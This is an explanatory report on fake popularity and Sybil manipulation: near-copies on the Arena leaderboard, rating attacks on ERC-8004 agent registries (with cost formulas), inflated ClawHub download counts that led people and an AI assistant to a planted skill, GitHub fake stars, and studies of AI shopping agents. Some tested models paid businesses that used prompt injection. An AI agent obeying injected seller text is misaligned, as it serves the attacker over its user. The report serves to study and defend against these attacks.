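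### How near-copies change other models' ratings

Extra entries can also change the ratings of other developers' models. Suppose models A, B and C have 100 votes between each pair. A beats B 60 to 40, A and C tie 50 to 50, and B beats C 65 to 35. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks entries by total wins, so A leads B by 110 to 105.

Now someone enters an exact copy of C, which gets the same results against A and B. A's total rises to 160 and B's to 170, so B overtakes A, although neither model has changed and every voter was honest. B's developer could exploit this by entering more models like C.

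The order changes because no single set of ratings fits these results. A beats B and draws with C, so under the Bradley–Terry model C should beat B, but B beats C. Real models produce such mismatches because they have different strengths on different kinds of questions. If the ratings predicted every result exactly, adding a copy would not change them. Fleisig and colleagues' simulations with copied models suggest that the effect is usually modest.

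A rating method is clone-robust if adding a near-copy of one model barely changes the other ratings. One approach is to make similar models share a single weight. If C and its copy each counted half, A would lead 110 to 105 again. Arena's reweighting, introduced in July 2025, gives less weight to battles that appear often but does not account for similarity between models. It may even increase the influence of a rarely shown copy.

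Near-copies also have legitimate uses. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard at both the "high" and "max" settings, which lets readers see whether the extra computation improves the answers. A leaderboard that used a clone-robust method could list both without counting them as two independent opponents.

### Product testing or a Sybil attack?

Developers normally finish training with several candidate models, and asking users which they prefer is a reasonable way to choose one. Arena permits these tests and knows who owns each anonymous model, so this was not a typical Sybil attack, in which the platform's operator mistakes one party for many.

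Readers of the leaderboard saw one score and could not know whether it came from one attempt or 27. When a developer makes many attempts, the part of its gain that comes from luck is undue influence obtained through many identities. This fits the definition of a Sybil attack, even though Arena allowed it. The part that comes from finding a better model through testing does not fit the definition, because the developer has earned it.

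Private testing within the rules is therefore better described as the use of duplicate entries than as an attack on Arena. It is also much easier to control than fake voting, because Arena does not have to find out who is behind each entry. Arena could show the number of tested variants beside each score and calculate the score only from votes cast after release. If Arena limited the number of variants, a developer who evaded the limit by entering models through shell companies would be committing a Sybil attack in the ordinary sense.

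## Measurements of reputation in the ERC-8004 agent registries

A registry on a blockchain publishes every rating, the address that sent it and the fee the sender paid. Researchers can therefore study manipulation in a working system, though they still have to infer which addresses belong to the same party. Arena keeps its full voting records private, so outsiders can only estimate how often people manipulate the votes.

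In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains: Ethereum; BNB Smart Chain (BSC), which is associated with the exchange Binance; and Base, a cheaper network that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Their data run from each registry's launch to 13 May 2026.

### Three registries and one rule

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents in registries that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August 2025, and the contracts have been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. The contributors work for the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase, according to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a guide to one version of the software.

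The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the web addresses where other programs can reach it. The Reputation Registry stores feedback. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks, such as a second party repeating an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the three networks.

To rate an agent, an address sends a transaction containing the agent's number, a value and up to two free-text tags, such as "uptime", that show what the value measures. The rater can add a link to a file with a comment or proof of payment. Raters can revoke their own feedback, which marks it as withdrawn but does not delete it, and anyone can attach a reply.

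The contract rejects feedback from an agent's owner and from any address the owner has authorised to manage the agent, but any other address can rate the agent. An owner can get around this rule by sending a little money to a new address and rating the agent from there.

Earlier versions required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, and one also required scores between 0 and 100. The designers conceded in that version, on Ethereum's standards site, that authorisation "only partially mitigates spam", because an agent can authorise its owner's Sybil identities. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the forum Ethereum Magicians, developers asked for the authorisation requirement to be removed, arguing that it inhibited feedback without improving it. The deployed contracts have neither restriction, so dissatisfied customers can complain without the agent's permission,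 as can competitors who have never used it.

### Who is registered, and who rates

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewer addresses | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Few of the 173,473 registered agents offered anything a buyer could use. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BSC, most had a valid file but declared no service. The same description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" appeared for 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC.

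Empty registrations can be honest. People reserve identities before an agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 to separate addresses. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are in use.

The three registries held about 155,000 feedback records from 3,767 reviewer addresses, counting an address once for each chain it used. On BSC, 76 addresses wrote an average of 387 records each. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file at the end of the study. Agents rarely gain or lose such a link after their first day, so most of these probably never had one. Without it, a customer could not have learned from the registry what an agent did or how to reach it. Most of the ratings of these agents therefore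 probably did not come from customers, whoever controlled the reviewer addresses.

A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that agents rarely rate each other and that the feedback network is sparse and weakly clustered. Methods that depend on a well-connected trust graph would have few connections to use.

### Values without a common scale

Xiong and colleagues found that the registries met none of the four conditions they set for using an agent's average score as a sign of trustworthiness. The values being averaged must measure the same thing on the same scale. A minority of false ratings must not be able to move the score arbitrarily. Each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it earns.

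The first failure follows from a deliberate choice to let developers record whatever they find useful. In examples from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 are both stored as 560, although a high response time is bad and high revenue is good. If an agent has that revenue record and one top rating of 100, the plain average of the two is 330.

Software can restrict an average to values with the same tag, but raters also use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, the 19 values tagged "review" had a median of 4, and the middle half ranged from 4 to 86. Some raters apparently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 recorded revenue. These are mostly legitimate uses of an open format, and they cause harm only when someone averages them with ratings.

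If reputation scores measured quality, an agent registered on two chains should have similar scores on both. Among 159 agents with feedback on BSC and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. Among 28 on Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. The test is weak because nearly all the BSC scores lay between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to compare, and because the owners themselves declared which registrations belonged to the same agent. Still, the results give a buyer no reason to think that a high score on one chain predicts a high score on another.

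### How false ratings move an average

The second condition fails because the contract's own summary is a mean and the values are almost unlimited. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one further rating moves the mean to any target τ if its value is

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could bring that mean down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9). The contract accepts values from −10^38 to 10^38. Additional honest ratings would increase the size of the negative rating the attacker needs, but not the fee for submitting it.

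Software that reads the registry can prevent this by capping each value, for example at 100. An attacker then needs several ratings at the maximum, vmax, to raise the mean to τ:

k = n(τ − m)/(vmax − τ), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 needs 20 × 5/10 = 10 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. The average number per rated agent was 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. Considering only tags that seemed to use a 0 to 100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed one more rating of 100 to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

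When ratings are capped, damaging a competitor can be much cheaper than promoting one's own agent. If the lowest permitted value is 0, lowering the mean of n ratings from m to τ takes n(m − τ)/τ ratings of zero. Raising an average from 80 to 90 takes one false rating for every existing one, but lowering an average from 100 to 90 takes only one for every nine. The agent with 1,552 ratings would fall to 90 after 171 zeros, which would cost about 46 cents at Base's median fee.

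Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the plain mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme values. A single rating can move an uncapped mean to any value, but an attacker must control about half of the ratings to do the same to a median. The median protects mainly against extreme values, so a large number of believable false ratings can still shift it. Suppose an agent has ten ratings, 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95, so that its mean and median are both 72.5. Five false ratings of 100 raise the mean to about 82 and the median to 85. Submitting 1,552 ratings, as many as the most-rated agent has, would cost only about $4 on Base, plus the cost of funding the addresses if the attacker used more than one.

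### Missing evidence and low fees

The third condition requires ratings to come from real interactions. Raters can attach proof of payment or a reference to a task, but 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC had neither. The contract does not check attached proofs.

Reviewers might have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues looked for any payment by Base reviewers in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, using the type of transfer on which x402 relies. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made such a payment to anyone during the study, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Because the test misses customers who used free services or paid another way, it shows that almost no feedback is backed by an x402 payment, but it does not show that almost no feedback is real.

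The fourth condition compares costs with gains. The median fee for one rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Since the median agent needs only one extra rating to reach 90, Xiong and colleagues treat these fees as the median attack cost. To measure what is at stake, they added up the x402 payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. Among agents that had received any, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the attack cost on Base, and the mean was $16.74.

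That ratio does not measure an attacker's profit, because past income is not what the attacker would gain. The study also did not examine whether buyers choose agents by score. The payment totals omit payments to shared wallets and payments in escrow, which a third party holds until the work is done. However, if a better score brings in one extra sale worth a few cents, it repays the fee on Base many times over. Judging by the same figures, most of these agents probably earned too little in early 2026 to attract a serious thief.

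### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new address cannot send a transaction until someone gives it money for the fee. The blockchain permanently records that first payment, so researchers can see who funded each reviewer. Someone who creates fifty reviewer addresses will often fund them all from one wallet.

Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers by this first funder. They also followed chains of funding, so if A first funded B and B first funded C, both B and C belong to A's group. If one address funded reviewers on different chains, they put those reviewers in one group. This method flagged the smallest share of reviewers on BSC (59.2%), compared with 73.5% on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base.

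In one group on BSC, 20 addresses linked by a single funder had written 21,863 records, about three quarters of all the feedback on that chain. The records covered only 312 agents, and nearly three quarters of the scores were exactly 70. The group submitted 6,295 records in its busiest 24 hours. In another group, on Ethereum, nine linked addresses wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

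The clearest case is on Base, where one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses never sent another transaction. Before submitting their ratings, 56 of the 80 had sent exactly eight transactions. Eighty independent customers would be very unlikely to behave this way. The headline figure of 90.6% probably leaves these addresses out, because the grouping method excluded smart contracts as funders. Xiong and colleagues found the operator by tracing the funding transactions separately.

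An ordinary reader can also notice copied text. Two entries in a public explorer of the registries, both titled *Feedback #1* (QuickNode, 2026), concern different agents, one on Base and one on Ethereum. They date from consecutive days in February, and both give a score of 100 for "privacy" with the same comment: "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." The comment is about the standard, not either agent. This suggests a template, but doesn't show who used it or why.

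### When a shared funder is innocent

Many people get their first cryptocurrency by withdrawing it from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same wallet. Such a wallet is often an ordinary address, so excluding smart contracts does not remove it. Xiong and colleagues describe no step that excludes exchange wallets, in the main text or appendices.

If an exchange wallet was the first funder of 1% of all addresses on Base, it would have funded about 31 of 3,073 unrelated reviewers, and the method would flag them all as one group. If most people used one of a few dozen such wallets, the method would flag nearly every honest reviewer. The risk of false flags grows with the number of reviewers, because a larger crowd is more likely to include two customers of the same exchange. Such false flags may partly explain the high figure for Base.

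Platforms create a similar problem. A company that signs up users and pays their first fees would be the first funder of all of them. Some addresses also act for several independent parties. In the *ERC-8004* thread, a developer described businesses whose agents pay through a regulated custodian, a firm that holds their secret keys. The custodian's key then signs both the payment and the feedback.

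The best-documented feedback gives another reason for caution. On Ethereum, all 40 feedback records with a payment proof or task reference came from flagged reviewers. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records with a payment proof, the same share as among records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless as a sign of honesty because anyone can fill in the field. But 669 of the proofs on Base contained a payment code that matched a settled payment, and 668 of those payments went into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Either people copied the codes or staged the payments, or the method flagged some real customers.

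The study does not estimate its false alarm rate or apply the same grouping to random addresses that had never rated an agent, which would be a useful control. If 80% of those addresses also shared a first funder, the 90.6% rate among reviewers would be little evidence of coordination. The abstract states that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but the method section treats the groups only as candidates, which is the better description.

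The method can also miss attackers who fund each address through a different exchange or intermediary, because the addresses then have no common funder. If researchers exempted exchange wallets to protect honest users, attackers could escape detection by funding all their addresses from one exchange.

The evidence of manipulation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages. On BSC, 76 addresses wrote all the feedback and 20 of them wrote most of it, so the scores there could not represent a broad customer base even if each address belonged to a different person. Base has thousands of ratings for agents without a registration file. Ethereum's figure of 73.5% is harder to interpret because the flagged reviewers wrote only 41.4% of the feedback.

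### What remains without the flagged feedback

Xiong and colleagues recalculated every score without the flagged reviewers. The last column of the table shows the median change for agents that had feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers.

| Chain | Feedback from flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no feedback | Agents with both kinds | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
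| Ethereum | 41.4% | 15.8% | 164 | −11.0 |
| BSC | 96.3% | 77.9% | 154 | +9.1 |
| Base | 92.6% | 86.8% | 2,677 | +0.2 |

The filter's main effect on BSC and Base is to leave most agents without a score. If the flags are right, those agents never had a reputation among independent users. But a site that applied the filter would delete most of its honest feedback if many of the flags are wrong.

On Ethereum, scores fall after the removal, as expected if owners had been promoting their own agents. The fall is largest for agents with a valid file and a declared service. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of these, and their median score fell by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers target the agents that buyers are most likely to choose. But working agents also have the most real customers, some of whom may share an exchange. The mixture of scales could also exaggerate the fall,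 because 268 Ethereum records use the tag "reachable", where 1 usually means yes. An agent left with only such a record would appear to drop from nearly 100 to 1.

On BSC, removing the flagged ratings raises the scores, because those ratings were lower than the others. An owner promoting an agent would be unlikely to give it only 70, and someone attacking a competitor would give it less. The repeated scores look more like the output of a program that rated many agents by a fixed routine, but the data do not show its purpose. It would be a mistake to call all such activity reputation inflation, even if one party controlled every address.

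### The designers' answer, and six proposed changes

The designers never presented the plain average as trustworthy. In the earlier version of the standard, they said that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents, and described the protocol's contribution as making feedback public in a common format. They expected other companies to build systems for deciding which reviewers to trust. In the deployed version, the summary function requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers.

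This is a fair answer to some of the criticism. The single rating of −155,000 has no effect on a buyer who leaves its sender off the list. But a buyer needs some basis for choosing whom to list, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist. Some services, such as Helixa on Base, calculate their own scores, but only their users benefit. Whoever chooses the reviewers also has the same power as someone who chooses the seeds of a trust graph.

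Xiong and colleagues propose six changes:

1. Define a standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from search results.
2. Keep a public list of tags that gives each one a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and define one tag for an overall rating.
3. Replace the mean with a median or trimmed mean, cap the values, limit each reviewer's influence and give weight to the number of distinct reviewers with evidence. One address on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
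4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least record whether it does.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake grows, through deposits or by weighting ratings by payments.
6. Provide a default filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity, limits each group's influence and extends the ban on self-rating to the owner's group.

They did not build or test any of these. The second is probably the easiest, and it would fix the confusion of scales without identifying anyone. The third would stop attacks that use one extreme value or one busy address, but an attacker could still spread ratings over many addresses. The fourth is a step towards systems such as Anduin and AgentValve, which use payment records.

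The sixth would build the weakness of first-funder detection into the standard. All the customers of one exchange might count as a single reviewer. If an agent's owner had used the same exchange, the contract could reject those customers' ratings of the agent as self-ratings. An automatic rule in a contract would discount or reject honest reviews before anyone had checked them, whereas a site that puts a warning beside suspicious feedback can correct a mistake.

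Xiong and colleagues disclosed their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and took its comments into account. Later posts in the *ERC-8004* thread mostly concern the Validation Registry, which its designers are still revising. They include an outside proposal for combining the verdicts of several validators, but no adopted change to the reputation rules. The percentages from May may no longer hold, because the registries have grown quickly. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 registered agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, about three times the number in the May data, although the two counts may not cover the same chains.

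### Buying an established reputation

Each agent identity is a token that its owner can sell or give away. On a transfer, the contract clears the agent's payment address, and the new owner has to prove control of a new one. The feedback stays because the registry stores it under the agent's number, so someone can buy an agent for its good record.

One agent registered on Base in February 2026 had about 1,200 reviews and had changed owners six times, according to *Agent8*, its profile in the RNWY explorer. The transfers may all have been between wallets of the same party, and RNWY warns that its flags describe patterns and not intent. But a buyer who sees only the average review score cannot tell which owner earned it.

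An outside proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would link an agent's registrations on several chains to one identity that its owner cannot transfer. This would prevent open sales, though an owner could still sell the wallet's private key. None of the six changes deals with transfers. More simply, software could count only the feedback given since the last transfer, whose date is on the blockchain. Even then, an owner can replace the model behind an agent without selling the agent, and the registry has no record of the change if the web address stays the same.

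## Fake popularity in agent and tool stores, and its effect on AI buyers

A false rating in an ERC-8004 registry costs its sender a transaction fee. Many stores that offer software for AI agents instead rank it by downloads or similar counts, which can be free to inflate. In early 2026, security researchers twice used a false download count to get strangers to install a program the researchers had planted. Other researchers tested AI shopping agents in simulated shops and found that they mostly follow ratings, badges and claims of popularity, though some models ignore a seller's own boasts.

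### False download counts on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on its user's computer and can work with email, calendars and other accounts. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Many users get them from ClawHub, a public store where anyone can publish a skill. Skills run with the assistant's access to the machine, so a malicious one can steal passwords and files.

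Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, tested the store when the assistant was still called Clawdbot. He published a skill with a harmless back door and found that the store counted every request to its download address, including repeats from the same person. He sent requests in a loop until the count passed 4,000 and the skill reached the top of the download chart. The Stack reported that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

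By March 2026, ClawHub's normal download route limited requests from each user or internet address, and counted at most one download of a skill per user or address in any hour. But the developers had accidentally left open an internal function that added one to a skill's count without any checks. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that the security company's researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then used the function to request more than 20,000 false downloads. The skill rose to first in its category within minutes.

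Over six days, users' machines ran the skill about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities. Each run sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. The number of people who installed the skill may be much lower, because one installation can run many times. Silverfort had no similar skill with an honest count for comparison, so the test does not show how many installations the false count caused. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's team fixed it in under 24 hours.

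Neither demonstration needed a Sybil attack, because a single source could add unlimited downloads. With the open function closed, an attacker needs many identities again. If the store still counts one download per address per hour, an attacker with 100 addresses can add 2,400 a day and reach 20,000 in a little over eight days.

The false download count also misled an AI agent. Silverfort asked its OpenClaw assistant to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, and the assistant picked the planted one, explaining that this skill had the highest score. ClawHub bases this score on both how well a skill matches the search and how many downloads it has. This was a single reported trial, but a more capable model could make the same mistake, because the score it sees already includes the downloads.

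ClawHub began scanning skills for malicious code after researchers reported several attacks in February 2026. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked between February and May. One evaded the scanners with an oversized file. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. Scanning can limit the harm a popular skill does, but it does not correct a false download count.

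### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, and earn points called karma. When it became famous in early 2026, it reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). The site did not limit how fast people could register agents, so one person with a short program could have added millions. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

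Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", in a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted. The ratio alone does not establish this, because a few owners with enormous fleets could produce an average of 88 agents each even if most owners had only one, and an owner may let an agent write its own posts. But the ratio shows that the number of agents was a very poor measure of how many independent parties took part.

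Outsiders could also change the data, which Wiz proved by editing a live post. Wiz warned that the flaw cast doubt on all votes and karma from that period. Moltbook secured the database within about three hours of Wiz's first message on 31 January. The fixes Wiz lists restrict access to the data but do not limit registrations.

### Bought stars on GitHub

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, has a much longer record of fake popularity. Its users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show appreciation. Developers often choose software by its stars, and investors consider them when judging start-ups, although stars correlate only moderately with actual use. Merchants break GitHub's rules by selling stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

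He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Their software, StarScout, looks for two patterns:

- An account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- At least 50 accounts and 10 projects form a group in which each project gets stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

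Merchants find the second pattern, called lockstep, hard to avoid because they reuse their accounts for many customers and have to deliver the stars by a promised date.

StarScout flagged 6 million stars on 26,254 projects as suspicious. Merchants' accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so some of these projects had probably bought no stars. To filter these out, He and colleagues kept only projects where suspicious stars made up more than 10% of the total and where, in at least one month, the project received more than 50 suspicious stars and fewer other stars than suspicious ones. This left 18,617 projects, about 301,000 accounts and 3.8 million stars.

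Nobody has a complete list of fake stars to check these results against. StarScout found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other researchers had documented. To look for false alarms, He and colleagues checked which projects and accounts were no longer on GitHub. About 90% of the flagged projects were gone, compared with 5% of randomly sampled projects. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. This is good evidence that most flagged projects broke some rule, but it doesn't prove that they bought stars, since GitHub also removes projects for other reasons, such as copyright violations.

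The names of many deleted projects suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise. They also read a random sample of 299 flagged projects that were still online. About 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations, and 15% concerned AI, including start-ups' products and code for academic papers. Partial records of GitHub's Trending page include only 78 flagged projects. AI was the largest category among them, at 32%.

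### Whether bought stars attract real ones

He and colleagues then tested whether fake stars bring real attention. They used a statistical model that relates the real stars a project gains in a month to the real and fake stars it gained earlier. They estimated that doubling a month's fake stars is followed by about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after, while doubling a month's real stars is followed by about 29% more the next month. From the third month on, a project with twice as many old fake stars gains about 3% fewer real ones.

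These are correlations, and He and colleagues warn that another factor could explain them. For example, inexperienced developers might be more likely both to buy stars and to build software that few people want.

If the estimates are right, buying stars is a poor investment for a start-up that hopes to build a lasting community, because the benefit disappears after two months. But two months would be long enough for the person behind a malware project, who may need only a few days. About 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days.

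### How AI shoppers respond to ratings and badges

Many people who use GitHub or ClawHub can look at the code before they install it, but someone who sends an AI agent to buy toothpaste may never see the listings. The value of fake reviews then depends on how the agent weighs them.

To measure this, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store called ACES. An agent sees eight Amazon listings for one type of product and has to choose one for a typical person. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types. They randomized the listings' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges in each version, so they could estimate how much each one affected the agent's choice.

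The table shows the results for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The reviews row is calculated from the published coefficients. For GPT-4.1, doubling the number of reviews multiplies the odds of a purchase by 2^0.739, or about 1.67, which raises 10% to 15.6%.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
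| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Suppose a product has 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, and its seller adds 25 false five-star reviews, bringing it to 125 reviews averaging 4.6. By the same coefficients, its chance of being chosen rises from 10% to about 17% with Claude Sonnet 4, 23% with GPT-4.1 and 18% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the store awards its "Overall Pick" badge by sales or ratings, false reviews could also help the seller win the badge, which would increase the product's chance of being chosen even more than the reviews themselves.

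When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%.

The badges had similar effects when the agents received the listings as plain data instead of a web page. Instructing the agents to prioritise price reduced the effect of "Overall Pick". The mock store had no separate product pages, so the agents could not read the reviews or check who had written them. In a real store, a careful agent might give less weight to 25 reviews that new accounts had posted in one week.

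### When sellers claim to be popular

In ACES, ratings and badges looked like the store's own information. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, tests claims that sellers make about themselves. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for the offer they choose. Some businesses add false statements to their descriptions, such as 50,000 satisfied customers or a listing in the Michelin Guide. Others use prompt injection, inserting text that the customer's agent may mistake for instructions.

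Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely resisted the false claims, and the manipulated businesses usually averaged less than one of three possible payments. The older GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses that made false claims and often made all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection.

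GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also tested in ACES, where review counts and badges clearly influenced them. Perhaps they give more weight to a store's figures than to a seller's claims. But the tasks also differed. The customers in *Magentic Marketplace* wanted particular dishes or services at a low price, so popularity was irrelevant, while the ACES shoppers had no stated requirements and had to judge quality from the listing.

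A later experiment shows that a seller's boast can affect a model's choice when two products are otherwise equal. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with the same specifications and ratings, but added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the price increase that each claim offset for headphones.

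| Claim in the seller's description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice" | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |

For GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 product. The jump from the second row to the third may come from the change in wording to "best-selling" as much as from the larger number. The prompts asked only for a recommendation and gave the models no way to check the claim.

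### Fast replies and duplicate sellers

Bansal and colleagues found a larger weakness, which sellers can exploit without making false claims. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever accepted the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer.

A seller could exploit this habit by registering duplicate entries. Suppose ten businesses reply equally quickly, so that each has a 10% chance of making the first offer. If one of them registers nine copies under other names, it controls 10 of the 19 listings and its chance rises to 53%. Bansal and colleagues did not test this attack. A market could prevent it by collecting offers for a fixed time and then showing them to the customer's agent together, provided the agent does not favour the first one on the list.

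### Newer models

The models in the ACES table came out in the first half of 2025, except GPT-4o, which is a year older. In a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which date from November 2025. They again report that agents prefer products with higher ratings, more reviews or the store's endorsement, but they do not give the size of these effects.

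Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping experiments using a system called ABxLab. Ratings, prices, product order and persuasive messages strongly influenced the models' choices and affected people's choices far less. This suggests that false ratings may help a seller more when the shopper is an agent rather than a person.

More reasoning seems to reduce some biases. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned less. They suggest that the information displayed about a product may therefore matter more than its place on the page. If so, false ratings would be more valuable.

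All these experiments used models older than the leading ones of December 2026, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. Better models may be quicker to dismiss a boast or an inserted instruction. But it is sensible to prefer a product with many good reviews unless the buyer can tell that the reviews are false. Being smarter doesn't help the buyer much with that if the store shows only an average rating and the number of reviews.

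### How common false counts are

O'Reilly and Silverfort showed that a false count could put a skill at the top of ClawHub and that people would then install it. Their demonstrations cannot show how many other skills had false counts, because researchers choose cases that are likely to work and rarely publish failures.

He et al. could estimate how common fake stars are because GitHub's public records show which account gave each star, and when. Suspected fake stars made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month. But in July 2024, about 17% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month were suspected of having run a fake-star campaign. Both figures leave out campaigns below StarScout's 50-star minimum, and some flagged projects may be innocent.

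A public download total has no such detail, so only the store can make a similar estimate. While ClawHub's internal function was open, false downloads raised a skill's total without passing through the normal route. If the store kept records of that route, its operators could compare them with the displayed totals to find the skills that had gained from the flaw. A large gap would not show who was responsible, since anyone could have inflated any skill's count.

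## Agent ratings computed from payment records

A false download may cost nothing, but a payment to someone else costs at least the amount paid. For a payment of w dollars, an attacker's costs are

to an honest seller: w + transaction fee

to a seller the attacker owns: transaction fee

A rating that counts every payment lets an attacker raise its score by moving money between its own accounts. Two designs from late 2026, Anduin and AgentValve, are meant to count only money that reaches someone else.

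### Self-payment in the x402 records

Most of the evidence comes from x402, whose payments are public. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) presents the transaction total on Base at the end of September 2026 as a sign of rapid growth in payments by AI agents, but the total does not separate purchases from self-payments.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. They sorted them by whether the money could be shown to have stayed within one wallet or a linked group of wallets.

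| Payer and seller | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Same wallet, or a group that no money leaves | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Linked, for example by a common funder | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| No link found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made nearly all the payments from a wallet to itself, about 27 million. They began in mid-November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. In another case, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single seller. The seller's wallet received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the funder, leaving $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment.

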